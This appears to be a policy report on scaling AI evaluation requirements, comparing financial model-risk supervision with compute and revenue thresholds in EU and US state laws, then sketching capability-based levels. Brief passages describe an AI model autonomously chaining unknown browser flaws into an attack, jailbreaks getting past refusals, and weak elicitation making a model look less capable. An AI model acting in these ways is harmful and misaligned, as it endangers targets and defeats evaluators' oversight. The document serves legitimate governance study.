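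The new guidance is also weak by design. The FDIC, quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), says that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. KPMG adds that criticism can still follow where poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to breaches of law. An examiner who finds the business-loan model in Tier 3 must therefore show more than bad tiering before objecting. This spares banks from having to fix harmless departures from the guidance. It would work badly for an AI regulator, because the purpose of setting an expected level of evaluation is to act on a gap before the harm occurs.

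### Supervising the AI that financial firms use

Guidance on AI in finance borrows heavily from model tiering but pays more attention to customers. In August 2025 EIOPA issued an opinion on what national supervisors should expect of insurers' AI governance and risk management. It covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it excludes systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Insurers should first assess each system's risk, using factors such as the scale and sensitivity of the data, the number of customers affected and how vulnerable they are, how far the system acts on its own, and whether it could discriminate. They should also consider the danger to themselves, such as whether a system's failure would stop a critical activity. They should then match their record-keeping, testing, human oversight and other controls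 to the risk.

Under this approach, an insurer needs to do little evaluation of a tool that sorts incoming complaints by subject, since a misfiled complaint can be moved. It needs to evaluate a tool that rejects motor claims by itself much more thoroughly, even if it has few customers, because each mistake costs somebody money and the insurer may not notice.

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), based its factors on what banks already did. Its earlier review, summarised in Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, describes risk assessments based on impact, complexity and reliance. Impact covers effects on the customer, the bank and other stakeholders. Reliance covers how much autonomy the bank gives the AI and how much people remain involved. MAS carried these factors into the draft guidelines it published in November 2025, which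 also distinguish materiality before controls from the materiality that remains after accounting for the firm's safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that the extent and sophistication of a firm's controls should depend on its risk exposure. Firms have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment, and a further year for those on testing, monitoring and staff. Risk assessments consider factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, suffice for low-risk uses. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain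 accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) lists proofreading emails, summarising internal meetings and designing marketing material as examples of these uses. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for much stricter scrutiny.

The wording about size also appears to have changed. Baker McKenzie describes a draft that firms were to implement according to the size and nature of their activities. The Business Times reports that, under the final version, firms should assess how to meet the expectations based on the nature and scale of their *AI use*. The difference would matter to a small lender that lets an AI system decide every application, because its AI use is extensive even though its activities are small.

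Each US state supervises its own insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafts tools for the states to share. Its AI evaluation tool is a questionnaire rather than a standard. The four exhibits cover the number of AI systems a company has, its governance, its high-risk systems and the data its models use. The answers shape the nature, timing and extent of any further examination, according to NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*. The tool also separates AI that supports a person from AI that augments a decision or automates a process. Coverager welcomes this distinction but warns that a single claims-handling system may do more than one of these things.

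The insurer's own judgment matters most, however, because the exhibit on high-risk systems relies on its assessment of risk and materiality. Regulators may ask how the insurer reached that assessment, but an insurer that judges its own systems leniently will have less to report. The definitions of materiality and risk assessment were still under review when the pilot grew to 12 states, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Two insurers could therefore use the same pricing model and assess it differently in good faith.

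Insurance trade groups heavily criticized the pilot even before it began, according to Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises companies to treat a request as effectively an early examination, since it may influence where regulators look next. That gives a company one more reason to call its systems immaterial. The commissioners' working group planned to revise the tool in September and October 2026, according to Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026). A shared definition of materiality would probably improve the tool more than another exhibit.

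In all three schemes, a firm's size matters much less than what its AI does, whom it affects, and how closely it is supervised. Supervisors can scale their expectations this way because they regulate the firms that use the AI, and those firms know how they use it, though they often know much less about the model. MAS holds institutions accountable for AI they buy from others, and expects them to assess its transparency, its explainability and their own contingency plans before they rely on it. If the developer tested the model badly, a bank can find out only by testing it again, with less access to the model and probably less skill than the developer.

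### Silicon Valley Bank and scaling by size

American bank supervisors scale their requirements mainly by size. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for bank groups with at least $50bn in assets. A 2018 Act raised that threshold to $250bn but let the Federal Reserve keep some standards for groups above $100bn. In 2019 the Fed wrote tailoring rules that sorted large banks into four categories, based mainly on total assets but also on other indicators such as foreign activity and short-term wholesale funding. Most banks with between $100bn and $250bn in assets fell into the least strict category, with fewer stress tests and looser liquidity rules.

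Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $71bn in assets at the end of 2019 and $211bn two years later. Its customers were technology start-ups and their investors, who knew one another and kept far more in their accounts than the $250,000 that deposit insurance covers, so about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. The bank had put much of these deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on bond sales, customers withdrew about $42bn. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100bn the next morning, and regulators closed it.

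The Federal Reserve published its review that April, under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also found that the tailoring rules had weakened supervision. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have faced the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. SVB would also have faced the Fed's stress test sooner. The new rules gave recently grown banks extra time, so its first test was not due until 2024. Barr added that the push for lighter regulation had made supervisors feel they needed more evidence before acting.

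Others blamed the failure on how supervision was carried out. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the tailoring rules as Barr's predecessor, denied that the rules had caused it, and Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the review was the work of a single board member. Much in the review supports their view. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had seen weaknesses in its liquidity and its management of interest-rate risk. They had authority to press harder than they did, and stricter standards add little when supervisors don't enforce the existing ones.

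The stricter tests might not have saved the bank either. The withdrawals of 9 March and those it expected the next day came to more than four-fifths of its deposits, and no ordinary liquidity rule assumes withdrawals on that scale in two days. The Fed's severe stress scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with very low interest rates. SVB's trouble came from high rates, so it could have passed without being tested on its main weakness.

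These objections are strong against the claim that the old rules would have prevented the failure, but weaker against the claim that they would have helped. With a shortfall in December 2022, supervisors would have had a clear breach three months before the run, when all they had was a long list of findings and managers who were slow to fix them. Supervisors who hesitate over a judgement may find it easier to act on a number. Barr's account of their hesitation suggests that the lighter standards and the poor execution were partly the same problem.

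However the dispute over blame is resolved, restoring the old $50bn threshold would have covered SVB, but also every other bank of its size, and most of them survived the same rise in interest rates. A measure that combined uninsured deposits with unrealised losses on bonds would have singled it out much better. Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed within weeks of SVB, also relied heavily on uninsured deposits. The combined measure is easier to choose now than it was in 2019, when interest rates were low and deposits seemed the safest kind of funding. Supervisors could at least use total assets without guessing which weakness would cause the next bank to fail.

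## Measuring a developer's materiality by size

American bank supervisors scale their requirements by dollars of assets. The laws that now bind AI developers instead use dollars of revenue and the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all mainly use size to decide which developers must assess their models for severe risks. But the harms these laws address, such as biological attacks and large-scale hacking, depend on what a model can do.

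### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 lets the European Commission presume that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, the provider has to meet the Act's safety requirements unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

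The designation procedure is meant to catch models that the compute threshold misses, but five of its seven criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, are also based on size. Three of them concern what went into the model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and its training compute, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy. Another two concern reach, measured by the number of registered end users and the impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 business users in the EU have registered. The two criteria not based on size cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools.

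Designation could cover the twelve-person virology firm, but somebody would have to notice the firm first, as with an override at Lloyd's. The model would also have to count as general-purpose, which a model trained only on virology might not. A designated provider can ask the European Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons.

Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Developers that decline to sign it, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply. The Commission can enforce these obligations from August 2026.

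### Two thresholds in three states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets one threshold for compute and another for revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

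New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same two thresholds as California's law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers, will supervise developers. The office can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large frontier developers must also file an ownership disclosure statement and share the cost of running the scheme.

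Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same thresholds. The state's emergency management agency administers it in consultation with the attorney general. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

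The main duties in the three states divide as follows.

| Duty | Frontier developer (over 10^26 FLOP) | Large frontier developer (also over $500m revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new model's intended uses, languages and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
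| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |

All the evaluation duties are in the right-hand column. A developer with a very large model and $400m in revenue must tell the public which languages the model supports, but doesn't have to say whether anyone has tested whether it can help with biological weapons.

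Even for large developers, these laws set few requirements for the quality of evaluations. The developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, and then do what it described. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with these requirements. A developer that promised modest tests and carried them out could probably pass.

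### A switch rather than a scale

Four invented developers show how little the duties vary once a developer is above the thresholds.

| Developer | Largest model | Revenue | EU | The three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | $2bn | Systemic risk presumed | No duties |
| B | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $450m | Systemic risk presumed | Basic duties |
| C | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $550m | Systemic risk presumed | Full duties |
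| D | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | $50bn | Systemic risk presumed | Full duties |

B and C have models of the same size, but C has all the evaluation duties because its revenue is $100m higher. D has trained a model with 45 times as much compute as C's and has about 90 times the revenue, but it has no further duties. Lloyd's would put firms as different as C and D at different expected levels. The law has two levels of duty in Europe and three in the American states.

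In the three states, the maximum fines don't grow with the developer either. California's maximum is $1m per violation, which is about 0.2% of C's annual revenue and 0.002% of D's. New York and Illinois allow up to $3m for repeat violations. A developer as large as D would worry more about the publicity than about the fine. In Europe the maximum does grow, because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

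California's stated intent is that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and New York's wording is nearly identical. Both laws also let a developer's framework include several tiers of capability thresholds. A developer can therefore test its more dangerous models more heavily, but no regulator sets how much testing each level of danger requires. The European Code of Practice goes somewhat further in matching the work to the risk.

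### The case for size

The best argument for training compute is that a developer knows the figure in advance. The AI Act's recitals expect providers to know before training ends that they will pass the threshold, because training takes considerable planning, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The calculation is short:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

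Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice. The total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the European threshold and about 60% of the American one. If the run continued, it would pass 10^26 after about 145 days. The developer can calculate this before buying the chips, so the regulator can prepare before the model exists, whereas a capability test can only be run once there is a model.

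Size is also fairly easy to check. A regulator can compare the developer's compute figure with its chip purchases and cloud bills, and can take revenue from audited accounts. Few developers will have much room for dispute, because models differ in training compute by factors of ten or more. Developer D would still be above both thresholds if its figure were 20 times too high.

It is harder to tell whether a developer close to a threshold has crossed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what should count towards training compute, since developers also use other models to generate training data, restart crashed runs and try techniques that don't work. A developer at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could fall on either side of the American threshold depending on what counts. The state laws settle whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, but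 they don't expressly address generated data or failed runs, so two states with identical wording could reach different conclusions about the same model.

Verification also depends on access to the developer's records. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to infer it from chips, prices and model behaviour. Journalists, researchers and rival firms therefore can't easily tell whether a developer has wrongly excluded itself from the requirements. This secrecy is a good reason to give a regulator the power to demand records.

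### Regulating the company or the model

Ball, a policy writer, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would determine which developers are covered by a characteristic of the company instead of the model's training compute. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The test could instead use spending on compute alone, or a combination of the two. The $1bn figure is illustrative, and they take no position on what covered developers should have to do.

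Their first reason is that much of the danger at a frontier developer doesn't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might combine a highly autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. Rules about the company could cover the risk from that combination, which rules about each model would miss.

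A company is also easier to define than a model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and modify models, so a duty attached to each "new model" would lead to disputes about what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their systems, and also when a decision is likely to raise capability or risk substantially. They expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would not have to update the threshold as often. A high spending threshold would also exempt small firms and let a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on frontier developers.

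They advised caution about using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. Experts disagree about what to measure, and a developer that would face regulation only after finding a danger has a reason not to look for it. A spending threshold applies whether or not the developer looks for dangers.

A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this trick, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They also think evasion would be obvious among so few firms. California's law already adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's.

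They have a weaker answer to the problem of dangerous capabilities spreading to firms behind the frontier. They concede that regulating the largest developers may not be enough if that happens, though they think it would still be necessary. Their scheme does not cover the virology firm.

Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, had argued for compute thresholds in comments on a California working group's draft report on frontier AI. They preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argued that the special problems of general-purpose models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, "who vary considerably". They said a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and judged that compute best met these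 criteria for the time being.

Arnold and Bernardo accepted that capability tracks risk more closely than compute does. They wanted to use compute as a first filter and correct it with capability tests. They also suggested lighter tiers for smaller developers and exemptions for models that have not added to a particular risk after months of use. A regulator would use compute to choose which models to look at first, then decide how much to ask for based on other evidence.

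The two positions suit different duties. An AI regulator could use spending to decide which companies need strong security and internal governance, and compute to decide which models need testing, much as Lloyd's separates managing agents from syndicates. Neither pair of researchers proposes this division.

The state laws combine the approaches in a less useful way, because they set their company threshold by revenue. Suppose a start-up spends $1.5bn of investors' money on research and earns $50m. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover it, but in California it would have only the basic duties if its model passed 10^26 FLOP, and none if it didn't. A developer may well be at its most secretive and least experienced while it is spending heavily and earning little. Because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, the start-up would also stay in the lighter tier for months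 after its revenue passed the threshold.

### Where size and danger part

Training compute has been a reasonable guide to capability because larger training runs have usually produced better models. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss models that reached it with less compute. The estimate is uncertain and concerns general language ability, so the rate for a particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower.

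In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the compute. The state laws count compute used to modify an earlier model, but a student can be a new model, and the laws don't expressly add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Arnold and Bernardo call distilled models a meaningful obstacle to compute thresholds. They suggest that rules against specific risks may have to cover such models, while developers could do paperwork once for a group of closely related models.

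Other gains come after training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time and computing power to reason. This extra compute doesn't count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and that its successor, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in both a few months later. The small models were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can also run dozens of such models in parallel on one task, and each model's training compute is a poor measure of what they can do together.

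Arnold and Bernardo partly answered this by pointing out that, with the same amount of compute at run time, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. Training compute is therefore still informative when a regulator compares models that use similar methods and have similar resources at run time. It is much less informative when the comparison is between an older model that answers at once and a newer one that reasons for an hour.

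GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, but it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, made this estimate in 2025; OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. OpenAI had apparently gained more from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another increase in size. A regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would have expected more testing of GPT-4.5, the weaker one. Future training runs may still be larger, because a developer that has found a better method can later apply it on a larger scale.

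Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the link between danger and the size of a company. They are only about four months behind the best closed models, so a capability that costs a frontier developer billions of dollars may soon be available to a firm with almost no budget. The virology firm could download an open model and fine-tune it on laboratory protocols for a few thousand dollars. California defines a frontier developer partly by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the compute used to train the downloaded model would not count as the firm's. The original developer might be large and have full duties, but its risk assessments would describe the model before the fine-tuning.

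Revenue is an even weaker guide to the danger of open models, because developers can give them away. A model downloaded ten million times might earn its developer nothing, while a company that sells a harmless model to thousands of offices could earn billions. Revenue is still a sensible measure of who can afford an audit, and California's law describes the $500m threshold as a way to identify "well-resourced" developers. But the same threshold also determines whose risk assessments the public can see.

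Size can also overstate danger. As chips become cheaper and budgets grow, training runs of 10^25 FLOP will become ordinary, and a model of that size may add nothing to what bad actors can already do with other models. Its developer would still have to ask for a waiver, and the AI Office would have to spend time on the request.

### Updating the thresholds

Forecasts suggest that fixed thresholds will soon cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. It expected each year to add more models than the last. The ranges are wide because investment could slow. The forecast would also be too high if developers moved more of their compute from training to run time.

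A relative threshold would avoid most of this growth. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Like Lloyd's quartiles for catastrophe exposure, a relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady even as every model became more dangerous. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether they were covered, because a rival's larger training run could take them out of scope.

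The Commission can change the European thresholds by delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. According to the Act's recitals, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk and may be based partly on the number of users. If GPT-5 needed less training compute than its predecessor, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its own falls short of that standard.

Of the three states, New York changed its thresholds most recently, in the amendment of March 2026. The amendment matched them to California's but did not make them follow capability more closely. From January 2028, the New York office must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends. Illinois must do the same by January 2029.

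The first review is in California, where the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that definition is consistent with the purposes of the state law. This alignment requirement could soon matter because the Trump administration wants a national law to replace separate state ones.

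The legislature accepted in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. But it told the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue meet most of these conditions, but developers cannot apply a test of a finished model's capabilities before training begins.

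## Measuring a developer's materiality by capability

Once a model exists, a regulator can test it for dangerous abilities that compute and revenue indicate only indirectly. Current laws leave most of this work to developers, who set their own capability thresholds and decide which ones a model has reached. No regulator appears to have turned these classifications into a measure of materiality, so the method below is an illustration. It combines what AI companies publish with what insurance and bank supervisors do.

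### Domains, thresholds and placement

The regulator first chooses which kinds of harm to measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies, whose most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can keep it safe. Automated research belongs to a wider domain, loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that nobody can reliably stop. The three domains used here are cyber, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

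The regulator then defines capability thresholds in each domain. Four levels would match the four levels of practice at Lloyd's. The levels for the two domains that involve misuse might be as follows.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fails even simplified versions of the harmful task |
| 2 | Helps with some steps but leaves the hardest to the user |
| 3 | Could help someone with basic training cause severe harm by known means |
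| 4 | Could replace rare experts in creating a new threat, or carry out a severe attack unaided |

For loss of control, the levels would describe how much a system could do unsupervised and how well it could avoid detection.

Next, the regulator places the system at a capability level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. When experts tested Astra against a hardened web browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer behind the browser. This places Astra at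 level 4 in cyber, but a regulator can't infer its level in biology from the classification.

Claude Opus 5.5, which the AI company Anthropic released three weeks later, has a different profile. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

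Opus 5.5 would therefore be at level 3 for chemical and biological weapons. It might be at level 2 for loss of control, because Anthropic judges it far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers. For cyber, Anthropic's summary compares the model with earlier ones and reports no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities. The summary doesn't give a named level for cyber, so a regulator would have to assign one.

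### Access and safeguards

The same capability matters more when more people can use it or when the system has more ways to act on it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system's affordances (what its surroundings let it do) alongside its capabilities and knowledge. For example, a model without an internet connection needs a person to launch an attack it has written, but a model with a connection and permission to run programs may be able to launch the attack itself.

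The regulator could then adjust the levels by rule. Open weights would raise the level in both misuse domains by one, because users can remove the model's safeguards. Powerful tools and long unsupervised tasks would raise the level for loss of control by one. A large number of users would raise a level only in borderline cases, since a few malicious people may be enough for a severe attack. None of these adjustments would apply to a domain at level 1, where there is little danger to increase.

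Good safeguards can seem like a reason to lower a developer's level, and companies rely on them heavily. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable, which has strict safeguards, to everyone and Mythos, which has looser ones, only to vetted customers. Anthropic also reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

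But the regulator wants the safeguards tested too, so it can't assume they work when deciding how much testing to expect. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. The rest got past the model's own refusals, though other layers of protection were in place. Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% after release to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology.

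A better solution is to record two levels of materiality, one before safeguards and one after, much as Singapore's draft guidelines did for AI in banks. The first would determine how much evaluation is expected. The second would help the regulator judge who should have access to the system.

### A profile instead of a score

The result is a profile with one level per domain. If the regulator averaged the levels, a developer at 4 in cyber and 1 in the other two domains would score 2, the same as a developer at 2 in all three. Both would face Intermediate expectations, although the first developer's model might be able to break into a power company and the second's could not. If the regulator instead took the highest level, the first developer would be Advanced in all three domains and would have to run a biology study on a model with almost no capability in biology.

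Wisakanto and colleagues combine their estimates for individual risks into a report card with aggregated figures. A total is useful for deciding whether a system should be on the market, but much less useful for deciding which tests its developer should run.

### Whether companies' thresholds are comparable

A regulator could save a lot of work by adopting the developers' own classifications, but only nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had capability thresholds in December 2025, and those thresholds didn't all cover the same domains. Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation, while Meta's covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks.

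Developers can also use the same label for different levels of capability. Under Microsoft's policy, a model that made it much easier for an unskilled person to build and use a known biological weapon would be Critical. The same model might be only High at OpenAI, which reserves Critical for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological agent from start to finish without human help.

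Companies also choose different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under Meta's test, a dangerous model could drop below the threshold if a rival released an equally dangerous one.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) points out that one company might therefore halt the release of a model that another would consider safe. It proposes a common list of levels, each with several examples of what a model at that level can do. For autonomy, one example at the third of four levels is fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at an AI company. A model belongs at a level if it can do any of the tasks listed there, or another task of equal difficulty or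 consequence.

Ayobami uses bank stress testing as a precedent. American banks once wrote their own stress scenarios, but after the financial crisis the Federal Reserve gave them common ones, which they could still run through their own models. A common scenario can leave every bank untested against the same risk, as the Fed's did with rising interest rates before Silicon Valley Bank failed. An AI regulator would therefore need to add to its list regularly.

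Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. If so, a model could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

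The European Code of Practice doesn't solve this, because each signatory defines its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For now, regulators should treat a company's classification as evidence and translate it into their own levels. Astra's classification deserves more weight than most because it went against OpenAI's interest by bringing delay and costly safeguards, even if it also brought publicity.

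### The circularity problem

If an AI regulator measures materiality by capability, it has to evaluate a system to learn how much evaluation to require, and a poor evaluation can make the system look harmless. Lloyd's doesn't have this problem with premium, because it can read a syndicate's premium from its business forecast, however good or bad the underwriting is.

For example, a regulator might put a model at level 3 in cyber if it solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Given a plain prompt, a certain model solves 12%, so its developer's expected level is Foundational. Foundational practice consists of running such tests with plain prompts. The developer has done this, so the regulator sees no gap between its assessed and expected levels. With better tools and several attempts, the model would have solved 55% and reached level 3, so the weak test led the regulator to hold the developer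 to a lower standard of testing.

One solution is to presume materiality from size. A developer above a threshold for compute or spending starts at the highest level in every domain and must produce good evidence to move to a lower one. This gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, but it only helps with large developers.

Cheap screening tests can cover the rest. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. METR wrote it for developers to adopt themselves, but a regulator could use the same sequence.

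1. The developer runs low-cost benchmarks of general ability, such as question answering, mathematics and programming. The model must score below a set threshold on every one.
2. It runs low-cost benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research. Again the model must stay below every threshold.
3. It checks that it hasn't specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.
4. If the model fails any of these conditions, the developer moves to fuller tests. It looks for tasks that a dangerous model would have to manage and that this one cannot do, even after serious attempts at elicitation, including fine-tuning.
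5. A committee and an outside organisation review the results. If they can't rule out a dangerous capability, the developer adds the necessary protections or halts work until it can.

The third condition would cover the twelve-person virology firm whatever its model scored. For the other thresholds, METR leaves the scores blank but lists results for comparison. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The threshold should be well below both, at perhaps 45%. A model that scored 50% would then go on to fuller tests, even though its score is far below the experts'.

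METR's template uses the frontier of early 2024 as its example of a cut-off, and many small models probably exceed it by now. A regulator that kept the old cut-off scores would require expensive tests of many harmless models. The regulator could raise the scores, but only after thorough tests of stronger models had shown which scores were still safe.

Another remedy is a safety margin, which the 45% threshold includes. A margin can also apply to the conclusion about whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release, and confirmed the classification 25 days after the announcement. A regulator could use the same standard and raise the expected level as soon as a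 developer can no longer rule out that its model has reached a threshold.

Even a sound classification goes out of date. METR's template calls for new tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one tested. New products can also change what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card on 29 September, less than four weeks after the launch, to cover always-on agents powered by the model. A regulator should treat a new product like this as an upgrade, even though the developer hasn't trained a new model.

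Developers also save work by comparing a new model with a stronger one that they have already tested. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research partly because the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is reasonable if the tests of the stronger model were good, but any mistake in them also affects the assessment of every weaker model compared with it. thezvi adds that a developer might restrict a model because it is dangerous, then cite that model as a reason not to worry about releasing a slightly weaker one to everyone. The comparison can show how capable the weaker model is, but not how much its wider availability matters.

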